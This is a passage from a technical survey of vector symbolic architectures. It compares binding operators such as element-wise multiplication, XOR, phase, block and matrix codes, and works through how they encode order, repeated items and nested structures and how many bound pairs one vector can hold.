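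The advantage is that a bound pair, a sentence and a single word are all vectors of $n$ entries. A sentence can therefore go into the item memory beside its own words, or fill a role in a longer sentence, without any extra units. The equal lengths also let a system add the plain vectors to the bound pair, which Plate recommends when a pair should resemble its members. In Martin and Doumas's example of a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin, fuzzy ⊛ cactus and fuzzy ⊛ penguin have a similarity near zero, just as the tensors do. But fuzzy + cactus + fuzzy ⊛ cactus has a cosine of about 1/3 with the corresponding vector for the penguin, because both contain fuzzy. A tensor product system can get the same result only by keeping the plain vectors on separate units.

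## Element-wise multiplication, XOR and other fixed-length operators

Circular convolution multiplies the Fourier components of two vectors. Element-wise multiplication skips the Fourier transform and multiplies the vectors' corresponding entries directly. The result, written $a \odot b$, is the main diagonal of the tensor product's grid, so binding two vectors of 1,000 entries takes only 1,000 multiplications.

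Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme (1998) binds vectors by element-wise multiplication. The usual version fills each vector with random entries of +1 and −1. Since $(+1)^2$ and $(-1)^2$ are both 1, every vector is its own inverse, so multiplying red ⊙ square by red recovers square.

Element-wise multiplication keeps only the diagonal of the two vectors' tensor product. In *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020) studied this loss when each vector is a sum of a few features from a known list. If the vectors are long enough, the diagonal still determines the full tensor product of the two short lists of features. In their simulations, about 40 entries were enough to determine the features in one vector, and about 140 were enough to determine the tensor product for two.

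### An example with eight entries

The table binds red to square and blue to circle, adds the two pairs, and then unbinds with red.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| square | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| red ⊙ square | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| blue | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
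| circle | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| blue ⊙ circle | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| sum of the pairs | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| sum ⊙ red | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the item memory contains square, circle and triangle, where triangle is (+1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1). The inner products with the last row are 8 for square, 0 for circle and 4 for triangle, so clean-up returns square. Unbinding with blue instead gives 0 for square, 8 for circle and −4 for triangle.

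The triangle is orthogonal to the square, so its score of 4 comes entirely from crosstalk with the blue circle. This size is typical because the crosstalk has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$. With 1,000-entry vectors, the right item would score about 1,000 and the standard deviation would be only about 45.

Half the entries in the last row are zero because the two pairs cancelled there, and the other half have the same sign as the corresponding entries of square. With two pairs, an entry can become zero but can't have the wrong sign. With three pairs, about a quarter of the entries have the wrong sign.

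### XOR and phases

Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes, from the mid-1990s, use vectors of 0s and 1s and bind them with XOR (exclusive or), which gives 1 where two entries differ and 0 where they match. XOR is the same operation as multiplying signs if we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1. In this notation, red becomes 00101101, square becomes 10001011, and their XOR is 10100110, which is the third row of the table written in 0s and 1s.

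The two schemes can still differ in how they add. Gayler's can keep the sums as whole numbers, while Kanerva's takes a majority vote at each position to get back to 0s and 1s, and breaks ties at random.

Phase codes generalise both ±1 multiplication and XOR. Each entry is an angle, or equivalently a complex number of magnitude 1. Binding adds the angles and unbinding subtracts them. If the only angles are 0° and 180°, adding them is the same as multiplying signs, since 180° + 180° is a full turn, just as −1 × −1 = 1. Only these two angles return to zero when doubled, so binding is its own inverse only in the ±1 case.

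Plate's convolution adds the angles of the Fourier components when it binds two unitary vectors, so it is a phase code in another basis. The only difference is that the Fourier components of $n$ real numbers come in mirror-image pairs, so a real unitary vector has about $n/2$ independent angles, while a phase code with $n$ entries has $n$.

### Sparse and block codes

Most entries are active in all these codes, whereas most neurons in the brain are silent at any moment. Sparse patterns, which are mostly zeros, also take fewer resources to store in an associative memory. But the operators described so far do not preserve a vector's level of sparsity. If two random binary vectors each have 10,000 entries, of which 100 are 1, multiplying them entry by entry leaves a single 1 on average. Convolving them spreads 10,000 products over 10,000 positions, so about 63 percent of the entries become nonzero.

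Block codes, which Mika Laiho and colleagues proposed for binding in 2015, divide the vector into equal blocks with one active entry each. To bind two vectors, we add the positions of their active entries in each block, wrapping around when the sum exceeds the last position. In blocks of ten, positions 7 and 5 add to 12, which wraps to 2. To unbind, we subtract 5 from 2 and get −3, which wraps back to 7. Because the positions wrap around, they can be treated as angles on a circle, so a block code is a phase code with a limited set of angles. With two positions per block, binding is equivalent to XOR.

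In Frady and colleagues' tests, block codes stayed perfectly sparse and recovered a single bound item without loss, while their own method for sparse vectors without blocks lost some information. However, block codes allow fewer patterns. A vector with 1,000 entries, 20 of them active, can carry about 138 bits if the active entries can be anywhere, but about 113 bits if each of 20 blocks must contain one active entry.

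Context-dependent thinning, an older sparse method, first combines red and square with OR, so the result has a 1 wherever either vector does. It then keeps only the 1s that coincide with a 1 in a shuffled copy of that result. Which 1s remain depends on both vectors, so they identify the pair. Each remaining 1 came from red or square, so the bound pair still resembles both, and we can find its members by searching the item memory, without unbinding.

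### Binding with matrices

Jan Gosmann and Chris Eliasmith proposed vector-derived transformation binding in 2019. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, its advantages over convolution are that it suits networks of spiking neurons better and recovers sequences more accurately. For vectors with 1,024 entries, it works like this:

1. Arrange the entries of the key in a 32 × 32 matrix and rescale it.
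2. Cut the other vector into 32 pieces of 32 entries.
3. Multiply each piece by the matrix and join the results.

Multiplying by the transposed matrix reverses the binding, but only approximately, because a random matrix of this size is only roughly orthogonal. Binding takes $32^3$ = 32,768 multiplications, compared with 1,024 for the element-wise product. Unlike convolution, the operation is not commutative, so swapping the key and the other vector changes the result.

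Stephen Gallant and Wendy Okaywe earlier proposed giving each role a full matrix. If that matrix is orthogonal, unbinding is exact, but for vectors with 1,000 entries, each role's matrix has a million. Generalized holographic reduced representations, from 2024, are a compromise between full matrices and phase codes. They replace each angle in a phase code with a small unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation, and bind two codes by multiplying the matrices at the same position. With 1 × 1 matrices, this is the ordinary phase code.

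### How the operators compare

Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) tested eleven systems on the same tasks in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*. The last column of the table shows how many vector entries each system needed to recover the members of 15 bound pairs from their sum, using an item memory of 1,000 vectors.

| Vector type | Binding operator | Inverse | Commutative | Pair resembles its members | Entries for 15 pairs |
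|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | XOR | self, exact | yes | no | 750 |
| ±1, whole-number sums | element-wise product | self, exact | yes | no | 490 |
| ±1, sums cut back to ±1 | element-wise product | self, exact | yes | no | 780 |
| real, between −1 and 1 | element-wise product | self, approximate | yes | no | 620 |
| real, normally distributed | circular convolution | approximate | yes | no | 520 |
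| angles | addition of angles | exact | yes | no | 340 |
| sparse, in blocks | addition of positions | exact | yes | no | 410 |
| real, normally distributed | vector-derived transformation | approximate | no | no | 550 |
| real, normally distributed | full orthogonal matrix | exact | no | no | 570 |
| small unitary matrices | matrix product | exact | no | no | not tested |
| sparse, no blocks | context-dependent thinning | none, uses search | yes | yes | not tested |

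"Exact" applies to a single pair. In a sum of pairs, crosstalk remains, as *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) points out.

Much of the variation in the last column comes from how the systems add vectors rather than how they bind them. The ±1 code needs 490 entries when it keeps the full sums and 780 when it reduces each sum to its sign, with nothing else changed. This increase is close to what theory predicts. The sign of a large random sum has a correlation of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ with the sum itself, so a system that keeps only signs should need $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ times as many entries. The sign-only version still uses less memory, because each sign takes 1 bit and 780 entries take 780 bits. A sum of 15 signs has 16 possible values and takes 4 bits, so 490 entries take 1,960 bits.

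The phase code needed the fewest entries, partly because each entry carries more information. Crosstalk per entry is lower because the cosine of a random angle has a variance of 1/2, while the product of two random signs has a variance of 1.

XOR, the element-wise product, convolution and the phase code needed at most about 4 percent more entries to store 15 pairs than to store 15 unbound vectors. The block code needed 28 percent more. Schlegel and colleagues suggest the increase was larger because they combined sparse vectors with OR, which makes the result less sparse.

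In another test, they bound a vector to 40 others in turn and then undid all 40 steps. Exact operators always recover the original vector. Of the three approximate ones, vector-derived transformation binding preserved the original best, followed by convolution and then the element-wise product of real numbers.

Two tests used real data. In the first, the systems had to identify which of 21 languages a sentence was in from its three-letter sequences. The phase code and the two matrix methods needed the fewest entries for high accuracy. Kanerva (2026), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, reports that the method identifies 97.3 percent of sentences correctly with ±1 vectors of 10,000 entries and more training text. In the second test, the systems had to recognise places from sequences of images taken in different seasons or lighting.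 Most roughly matched a standard method that makes many more comparisons, but the sparse codes often did worse. Their results are weak evidence against sparse binding, because converting the images to sparse vectors had already reduced performance by about 22 percent.

Neither of these applications involves unbinding. They only compare sums, so they test whether different combinations get different vectors, not whether a system can recover their parts. The phase code did well on both kinds of task, so it is a sensible default unless memory, sparsity or order matters more.

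### Whether an operator should be its own inverse

Kanerva's best-known example asks, "What is the dollar of Mexico?" Start with a vector for each country:

$$\text{US} = \text{name}\odot\text{USA} + \text{currency}\odot\text{dollar} + \text{capital}\odot\text{Washington}$$

and the same for Mexico, with Mexico, peso and Mexico City as the fillers. Multiplying the two records gives nine terms. In three of them the roles match and cancel, and one of these is dollar ⊙ peso. Multiplying the whole thing by dollar therefore gives peso plus eight terms of noise, and clean-up finds peso.

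Schlegel and colleagues argue that this method needs a self-inverse operator, and that other systems have to keep both records and look up the dollar's role first. However, Frady and colleagues do it with a single vector using block codes, which are not self-inverse. They bind Mexico's record to the inverse of the US record, which produces a term with peso bound to the inverse of dollar. Binding this to dollar leaves peso. The remaining advantage of a self-inverse operator is that the same vector also answers "What is the peso of the US?", whereas the block-code vector has to be inverted first.

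### Newer operators

Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024), in *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, bind real vectors by multiplying entries and unbind by dividing. Division is exact but unstable near zero, so they draw the entries from two narrow clusters on either side of zero. Long chains of binding and unbinding then lose nothing. They also tested networks that classify images after binding each one to a secret random vector. Average accuracy over five datasets was 77.2 percent, compared with 75.9 for ±1 vectors and 67.1 for convolution. The small lead over ±1 vectors is unsurprising because the two codes are nearly the same. With 1,024 entries and clusters centred on +1 and −1, entries typically differ from ±1 by only about 3 percent.

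Most of the gains reported in 2025 and 2026 are in speed or in handling direction. *Beyond LLMs, Sparse Distributed Memory, and Neuromorphics* (2026) describes hardware that binds with XOR and bit shifts. Binding takes on the order of $n$ steps, compared with $n \log n$ for convolution, and each step is a bit operation instead of a floating-point one. XOR codes have had the same advantage since the 1990s, so the paper's contribution is more the hardware than the operator.

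The small-matrix operator has better evidence. *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (2025) compared several binding operators for finding paths through a network of facts, where direction matters, and this one performed best. But Chung, Lillemark and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Space Projection and Unified Complex-Valued Acceleration…*, found that classifying short sequences with it took 12 to 38 times as long as with a phase code. They removed almost all of this gap by listing the matrix entries in one long vector after binding, which leaves every similarity unchanged. Their custom chip also used 16 to 19 times less energy per operation than a graphics card, although a dedicated chip would probably save energy with other operators too.

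### How much a pair should resemble its parts

With nearly all these operators, red ⊙ square resembles neither red nor square. As with the tensor product, it is also dissimilar to red ⊙ circle, although both objects are red. Gayler describes addition as preserving similarity and binding as destroying it.

A simple calculation shows why designers accept this. Let $s$ be the cosine between two pairs that share one member, such as a red square and a red circle, and suppose that pairs with no shared member have a cosine of 0. Add the vectors for a red square and a blue circle, each of length 1, and test the sum for different objects. The red square scores 1. The red circle, which is absent, scores $s$ from each of the two objects, or $2s$ in total. The margin between a real object and a false one is therefore

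$$1 - 2s$$

For a plain sum of attributes, $s$ = 1/2 and the margin is zero, which is the original binding problem. For a pure binding operator, $s$ = 0 and the margin is 1. Plate's mixture of the plain vectors and the bound pair has $s$ = 1/3 and a margin of 1/3. Context-dependent thinning makes $s$ adjustable, because using more shuffled copies keeps more 1s and brings the result closer to a plain combination.

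A larger $s$ lets a system find every red object by comparing whole object vectors with the vector for red, without unbinding them. But random crosstalk shrinks only with the square root of the number of entries, so a system with a margin of 1/3 needs roughly nine times as many entries as one with a margin of 1 to be equally reliable.

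## Order, repeated items and nesting

A binding operator only combines two vectors. To encode a whole scene or sentence, a designer also has to decide which vectors to bind and which to add. A poor choice gives two different structures the same vector, even if the operator works perfectly.

In *Foundations of Language* (2002), the linguist Ray Jackendoff set four challenges for any theory of how neurons handle such structures. Gayler answers them with vector symbolic architectures, and *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition* (2006) addresses them with a different kind of model.

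One challenge is the number of bindings a sentence requires. Jackendoff analyzes the sounds, grammar, meaning and spatial layout of "The little star's beside a big star", and by Gayler's informal count the analysis has about 130 elements and 160 relations between them. Listeners assemble all this in the time it takes to understand one sentence, usually one they have never heard before. Binding operators are fast enough in principle, since they need a single pass and work equally well on new pairs of vectors.

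Another challenge is that grammatical rules contain variables, which can stand for many different words. A system can bind a variable to its value just as it binds a role to its filler. It can also substitute one item for another. With ±1 vectors, multiplying $x \odot y$ by $x \odot b$ gives $b \odot y$, because the two copies of $x$ cancel. This replaces $x$ with $b$ in every term of a sum that contains $x$. (It also replaces $b$ with $x$, and it turns terms containing neither into noise.)

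Jackendoff also asks that a structure work the same way in working memory and long-term memory. Many networks hold current items as activity vectors and lasting knowledge as connection-weight matrices, so the formats differ. In a vector symbolic architecture, both can be vectors of the same length.

The remaining challenge, which Jackendoff calls the "problem of 2", is to represent two things of the same kind.

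### Two stars

Adding the vector for star to itself gives

$$\text{star} + \text{star} = 2\,\text{star}$$

Adding the vector for "star" to itself gives the same vector at twice the length. We might be able to infer from the length that there are two stars, unless the system rescales its sums. But the sum doesn't represent the stars separately, so we can't describe one as little and the other as big.

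Binding each size to star seems to solve this. The vectors little ⊙ star and big ⊙ star are nearly orthogonal, so their sum keeps them apart. However, the method fails if we describe one star by its size and the other by its colour:

$$\text{little}\odot\text{star} + \text{red}\odot\text{star} = (\text{little}+\text{red})\odot\text{star}$$

The right-hand side is also the code for a single star that is both little and red. Convolution and the tensor product also distribute over addition, so switching to either one doesn't remove the ambiguity.

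Gayler's repair is to give each object a frame, which is a set of role–filler pairs, and to bind the whole frame to a vector that identifies it:

$$\text{frame}_1\odot(\text{kind}\odot\text{star} + \text{size}\odot\text{little}) + \text{frame}_2\odot(\text{kind}\odot\text{star} + \text{colour}\odot\text{red})$$

We would bind all three pairs to frame<sub>1</sub> for one little red star, so the two scenes now have different vectors. To find the size of the first star, we multiply the sum by frame<sub>1</sub> ⊙ size and clean up the result.

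### Computing a frame's identity

If the identity vectors are assigned arbitrarily, the same scene has two different codes, depending on which star gets frame<sub>1</sub>. A scene with six objects has 720 codes, the same number as with six interchangeable slots.

Gayler computes the identity from the frame's contents using a permutation, which shuffles the entries of a vector in a fixed way. Shuffling a random vector makes it nearly orthogonal to the original, and reversing the shuffle recovers the original exactly. If $a$ is the sum of a frame's role–filler pairs and $P$ is the permutation, the code for the frame is

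$$P(a)\odot a$$

To see what this does, write $p$ for kind ⊙ star, $q$ for size ⊙ little and $c$ for colour ⊙ red. The frame for the little star is

$$P(p+q)\odot(p+q) = P(p)\odot p + P(p)\odot q + P(q)\odot p + P(q)\odot q$$

Each property is now bound to every other property of the same object. A single little red star has the terms $P(q)\odot c$ and $P(c)\odot q$, which bind little to red and are absent from the sum of a little star and a red star. We can also use one property to find the others. Multiplying the sum of the two frames by $P(q)$ gives $p + q$ plus noise, so the little object is a star.

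The shuffle is necessary because without it the code would be $a \odot a$, in which $p \odot p$ would be a vector of 1s whatever $p$ was. The term $p \odot q$ would be kind ⊙ star ⊙ size ⊙ little, which doesn't show whether "star" is the kind and "little" the size or the other way round.

Two frames with identical contents still get identical vectors, which Gayler considers quite reasonable. If the stars differ only in position, the designer can add position to each frame.

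A less obvious limitation is that this code records only pairs of properties. Consider two scenes with four objects each:

- little red square, big red circle, big blue square, little blue circle
- big red square, little red circle, little blue square, big blue circle

No object appears in both scenes. But each pair of properties, such as red and square or little and circle, occurs exactly once in each scene, so the sums of the frames are identical. Multiplying three differently shuffled copies of $a$ instead of two would separate these scenes, but each frame would then have 27 terms instead of nine, which adds crosstalk. Arbitrary identity vectors avoid this problem, but they give each scene many codes.

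### Keeping order

Sequences can also contain repeated items. One method that Plate describes links each item to the next, so the sequence A, B, C becomes A + A ⊛ B + B ⊛ C. We unbind with A to find B, then with B to find C. But A comes before both B and C in the sequence A, B, A, C, so unbinding with A returns a mixture of the two. Binding each item to the whole sequence before it, or to a vector for its position, fixes this.

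Direct binding also loses order if the operator is commutative. Suppose Ann ⊙ Bob means that Ann follows Bob on a social network. This vector equals Bob ⊙ Ann, so we can't tell who follows whom. Gayler (1998), in *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy*, notes that other binding systems avoid ambiguities by assuming that no item serves as both a role and a filler. That assumption fails here because anyone can follow or be followed. Shuffling the second vector before binding solves the problem, since Ann ⊙ $P$(Bob) differs from Bob ⊙ $P$(Ann).

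A permutation can even replace multiplication. Take duck = (2, 0, 1) and capybara = (0, 1, 3), and let the permutation move each entry one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. If we shuffle only the lower animal, a duck on a capybara is

$$(2,0,1) + (3,0,1) = (5,0,2)$$

and a capybara on a duck is

$$(0,1,3) + (1,2,0) = (1,3,3)$$

For longer sequences, we can leave the first item's vector unchanged, shuffle the second once, shuffle the third twice, and so on. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* describes two ways to combine the resulting vectors. Adding them gives similar sequences similar vectors, so two five-item sequences that differ in one position have vectors with a cosine of about 0.8. Multiplying them instead gives those two sequences nearly orthogonal vectors. The better choice depends on whether the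 system needs to detect similar sequences or distinguish between them.

### Matrices as roles

Shuffling a vector is the same as multiplying it by a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the general method, which represents an ordered pair using two fixed matrices:

$$r = Ax + By$$

This is a sum, and yet it keeps order. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives $Ay + Bx$, and the difference between the two codes is

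$$(Ax+By) - (Ay+Bx) = (A-B)(x-y)$$

This is zero only if $A - B$ maps $x - y$ to zero, which practically never happens with random matrices. Adding a tag to each item, as in $(x + t_1) + (y + t_2)$, fails because it leaves both items unchanged, so $A$ and $B$ are both the identity matrix and $A - B$ is zero. A matrix transforms the item, so the duck's contribution to the sum depends on its place.

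Binding to a fixed role vector is a special case of multiplying by a matrix. Plate points out that convolution with a fixed vector can be written this way, and element-wise multiplication corresponds to a diagonal matrix containing the role's entries. So agent ⊛ John + object ⊛ Mary also has the form $Ax + By$, where $A$ and $B$ are the matrices for agent and object, and $x$ and $y$ are the vectors for John and Mary.

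To test whether a feature $v$ is present in the first item, we take the inner product of $r$ with $Av$, and for the second item we use $Bv$. If $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices, $Av$ and $Bv$ are nearly orthogonal, but there are two test vectors for each feature. The extra test vectors increase the error and, if trained networks use such codes, could make their features harder to catalogue.

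As with other kinds of binding, the roles have to be suitable. Using one matrix for "colour" and another for "shape" would not distinguish the two pictures of coloured shapes.

### Roles inside roles

Keeping track of order becomes harder when a filler has roles of its own. Plate notes that commutative binding can confuse the agent of the object with the object of the agent. A family tree shows the same problem. Suppose someone's maternal grandparents are Ann and Bob, and their paternal grandparents are Cleo and Dan. If we bind each grandparent to "mother" or "father" and then bind each couple to the parent they belong to, we get

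$$\text{mother}\circledast(\text{mother}\circledast\text{Ann} + \text{father}\circledast\text{Bob}) + \text{father}\circledast(\text{mother}\circledast\text{Cleo} + \text{father}\circledast\text{Dan})$$

$$= \text{mother}\circledast\text{mother}\circledast\text{Ann} + \text{mother}\circledast\text{father}\circledast(\text{Bob}+\text{Cleo}) + \text{father}\circledast\text{father}\circledast\text{Dan}$$

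Bob is the mother's father and Cleo is the father's mother, but swapping them leaves the total unchanged.

A self-inverse operator makes this worse. With ±1 vectors, mother ⊙ mother ⊙ Ann equals Ann, and father ⊙ father ⊙ Dan equals Dan. The sum then contains Ann and Dan without their roles, so swapping them leaves it unchanged.

One fix is to give each kind of frame its own roles, so that the agent of causing differs from the agent of eating. But if these roles are completely unrelated, we can no longer use a general agent role to find who did something. Plate compromises by making each specific role half general and half unique. The key for "agent of eating, within the object of causing" then has an expected similarity of 1/4 to the key for "object of eating, within the agent of causing". With fully general roles, the two keys would be identical.

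Frame-specific roles can't solve the problem in the family tree because all its frames are the same kind. For such cases, Plate suggests shuffling the two inputs to the convolution differently, which makes the operation neither commutative nor associative. Without associativity, we have to undo nested roles one at a time instead of combining them into a single key.

Another solution is to use matrices as roles. Wattenberg and Viégas represent a tree by multiplying each left branch by one random matrix and each right branch by another, then adding the results at every level. Multiplying by the "mother" matrix and then the "father" matrix generally gives a different result from multiplying in the opposite order, so Bob and Cleo get different codes.

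Permutations need some care here. Suppose we use the earlier scheme for lists, where the second item gets one shuffle and the third gets two. The nested list [A, [B, C]] becomes

$$A + P(B + P(C)) = A + P(B) + P(P(C))$$

which is exactly the code for the flat list [A, B, C]. Using a separate random permutation for each position avoids this.

### A sentence inside a sentence

Plate tested nesting by extending his simulation of simple sentences with 512-entry vectors. If $s_1$ is the vector for "Mark ate the fish", then "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" is

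$$s_2 = \frac{\text{cause} + \text{agent}_{\text{cause}}\circledast\text{hunger} + \text{object}_{\text{cause}}\circledast s_1}{\sqrt3}$$

The result still has 512 entries. Because convolution distributes over addition, the last term contains object<sub>cause</sub> ⊛ agent<sub>eat</sub> ⊛ Mark, so Mark's role in the whole structure is "the agent of the eating that hunger caused".

The faster way to find out who ate is to convolve $s_2$ with the approximate inverses of both roles at once and then clean up the result. The slower way is to recover the inner sentence, clean it up, and extract the agent from the clean copy.

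| Step | Closest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent of eating, in one step | Mark 0.27 | Paul 0.23 | Luke 0.22 |
| Object of eating, in one step | the fish 0.39 | fish 0.24 | food 0.23 |
| Inner sentence, before clean-up | "Mark ate the fish" 0.63 | "John ate" 0.46 | eat 0.43 |
| Agent of eating, after clean-up | Mark 0.62 | John 0.47 | Paul 0.41 |

Both methods gave the right answer, but the one-step method barely separated Mark from Paul. This is mostly predictable, because the encoding divides Mark's term by $\sqrt3$ twice, once in each sentence. That lowers Mark's expected margin over other people from 0.19 to 0.11, while the noise stays about the same.

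Extending Plate's error calculation, we estimate that the one-step method would pick the wrong person for about 2 percent of random choices of vectors with three other people in the item memory, and about 20 percent with 100 others. Plate's corresponding upper limits for the simple sentence are 0.4 and 1.6 percent. Unitary role vectors would reduce the extra noise from binding twice, but Mark's term would still be smaller.

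The apparent advantage of clean-up depends on "Mark ate the fish" already being in the item memory, as it was in Plate's test. A system that handles new sentences must store each inner sentence when it builds the outer one, and another system that receives only the final vector can't clean it up in this way. If the inner sentence were missing from Plate's item memory, the closest match would be "John ate", with a fairly high score of 0.46, and the next step would name John as the one who ate. The one-step method needs only the individual people in the item memory, so it can handle new sentences. Its mistakes are also less drastic, because even when it can't tell Mark from Paul, it shows that a person did the eating.

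### What the designer has to choose

The operators leave at least three decisions to the designer: which roles to use, which role–filler pairs belong in the same frame, and how to break a structure into frames. Plate treats hunger as the agent of a causing frame. Someone else might encode "Mark ate the fish because of hunger" as a single eating frame with an extra role for the reason. Both choices are sensible, but the two vectors would have little in common even though the sentences mean nearly the same thing.

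The same frames can be encoded as a vector in different ways. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing* gives the example of a dog, Spot, biting Jane and causing her to flee. In one encoding, each frame contains role–filler pairs, such as bite<sub>agent</sub> bound to Spot, along with unbound copies of Spot and Jane. Another encoding replaces the role vectors with permutations. According to the survey, recovering the parts requires knowing which operations built the vector, so a decoder for one encoding won't work on the other.

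Gayler thinks this burden partly explains why vector symbolic architectures were so little known in 2003. Individual operations are easy to work with, but complete systems are hard to design, and training can't make up for a poor design as it often can in ordinary neural networks. Designers could then easily build a system that filled in a fixed template, but no available system could select the right template for a sentence on its own.

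## How many bound pairs fit in one vector

Even a well-designed encoding can hold only a limited number of pairs in one vector. Each pair we add contributes crosstalk when we read out any other pair, and eventually we can no longer pick out the right item. Unlike the ambiguity of a plain sum, crosstalk shrinks relative to the signal as vectors get longer, so we can calculate how long the vectors must be for a given number of pairs.

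### Crosstalk from the other pairs

Take $k$ keys $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and $k$ items $b_1, \dots, b_k$, all random ±1 vectors with $n$ entries. Bind each key to its item by element-wise multiplication and add the results to get $T$. Multiplying $T$ by the first key gives

$$a_1 \odot T = b_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{k} a_1 \odot a_j \odot b_j$$

Each term in the sum on the right is a product of three random vectors, so it looks like a new random vector unrelated to any item.

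The inner product of this result with $b_1$ is $n$ plus noise. Each of the $k-1$ other pairs contributes a sum of $n$ random ±1 values, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$, so the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(k-1)n}$. The inner product with an item that isn't in $T$ is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{kn}$.

With 1,000 entries and 10 pairs, the right item scores about 1,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 100. With 100 pairs the right item still scores about 1,000, but the noise rises to 316. The ratio of signal to noise is

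$$s = \sqrt{n/k}$$

which is 10 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Storing twice as many pairs at the same ratio takes vectors twice as long.

### How many candidates the right item has to beat

For clean-up to succeed, the right item has to score higher than every other vector in the item memory. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, give the probability that it does. With $D$ candidates,

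$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-h^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[\Phi(h+s)\big]^{D-1}\,dh$$

Here $h$ is the noise in the right item's score, in standard deviations, and $\Phi(h+s)$ is the chance that a given rival scores lower. The exponent appears because all $D-1$ rivals must score lower.

For 100 pairs in a vector of 1,000 entries, the formula gives 98.7 percent correct answers with two candidates, 85 percent with 27 and only 47 percent with 1,000. For 10 pairs, even a million candidates would cause less than one error per million queries. The tails of the normal distribution fall so steeply that a modest increase in $s$ makes up for a huge increase in the number of candidates, $D$. The required vector length therefore grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Schlegel and colleagues found this logarithmic pattern in the systems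 they tested, using sums of ten vectors.

The formula also predicts the required vector length well. For 15 pairs, 1,000 candidates and 99 percent accuracy, it gives about 490 entries, the same number that Schlegel and colleagues measured for ±1 vectors with whole-number sums.

Changing the kind of vector doesn't seem to increase capacity. Frady and colleagues got the same accuracy from ±1 vectors, normally distributed vectors, phase codes and random rotation matrices. They also trained a network with 1,000 units to choose its own vectors for storing random sequences, and its accuracy only matched the formula's prediction. Noise has a predictable effect. Flipping the sign of a random 10 percent of the entries lowers accuracy about as much as shortening the vector by 36 percent.

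### Finding every pair without the keys

Plate analysed a harder task for circular convolution, in which we don't know which items are in the vector and have to test every possible pair. With 1,024 items, that means about half a million tests. If $m$ is the number of items and $q$ is the chance of making even one error in the whole search, the required length is approximately

$$n = 4.5\,(k+0.7)\,\ln\frac{m}{30q^4}$$

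Plate fitted this expression to numerical solutions. For three pairs, 1,024 items and a 1 percent chance of error, it gives

$$n = 4.5 \times 3.7 \times \ln\frac{1024}{3\times10^{-7}} \approx 16.65 \times 21.95 \approx 365$$

This explains why three pairs fit comfortably in Plate's 512 entries. Ten pairs would need about 1,060 entries, but three pairs would need only about 480 even if the number of items rose to a million. Testing every pair takes many more entries than finding the partner of one known key. With ±1 vectors, fewer than 100 entries are enough to find that partner among 1,024 items with a 1 percent chance of error.

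The formula assumes that the items are unrelated and that each appears in only one pair. Vectors must be longer when items share features, as Mark and John do in Plate's sentences. For nested structures, $k$ is roughly the number of terms after multiplying everything out, so "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" counts as five.

### Half a bit per entry

Capacity can also mean the amount of information we can retrieve from a vector. Identifying one of 27 symbols (the letters and a space) provides $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ bits. Adding symbols to a vector increases what it stores but makes each answer less reliable, so the total information retrieved rises to a peak and then falls. Frady and colleagues put the peak at nearly 0.4 bits per vector entry for 27 symbols and at over 0.5 for large sets of symbols. They calculate that Plate's approximation would have given only 0.11 to 0.15.

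The higher figure is correct but easy to misread, because it is reached when many individual answers are wrong. At the peak for an alphabet of 27 symbols, the formula implies that a vector of 1,000 entries holds about 170 symbols and that about a third of the answers are wrong. Getting reliable answers at that density would require an error-correcting code spread over many symbols. If 99 percent of individual answers have to be right, the vector holds about 47 symbols, or 0.22 bits per entry.

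### Measured limits

Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, measured how many random vectors they could add before the vectors became hard to recognise in the sum. They counted a vector as recognisable if its cosine with the sum was above a threshold, either $2/\sqrt n$ (weak) or $3/\sqrt n$ (strong). They set the limit at the point where most of the added vectors fell below the threshold.

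The table compares their results with two stricter limits, which we can calculate from the formulas above for an item memory of 1,000 vectors.

| Entries | Plain sum, weak threshold (measured) | Plain sum, strong threshold (measured) | Pairs, known key, 99% of answers right (calculated) | Pairs, no keys, 99% chance of no error at all (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| 512 | 100 | 50 | 16 | 4 |
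| 1,024 | 200 | 100 | 31 | 10 |

The columns differ mainly because they use different standards of success. Binding itself adds little crosstalk. The cosine between a sum of $k$ vectors and one of its members is about $1/\sqrt k$, which falls to the weak threshold at $k = n/4$ and the strong one at $k = n/9$. These predictions are slightly above the measured limits. But at either limit about half the members fall below the threshold, and about 23 of every 1,000 unrelated vectors exceed the weak threshold by chance. So recognition breaks down at about 200 vectors in 1,024 entries, and a system that needs reliable answers should store far fewer.

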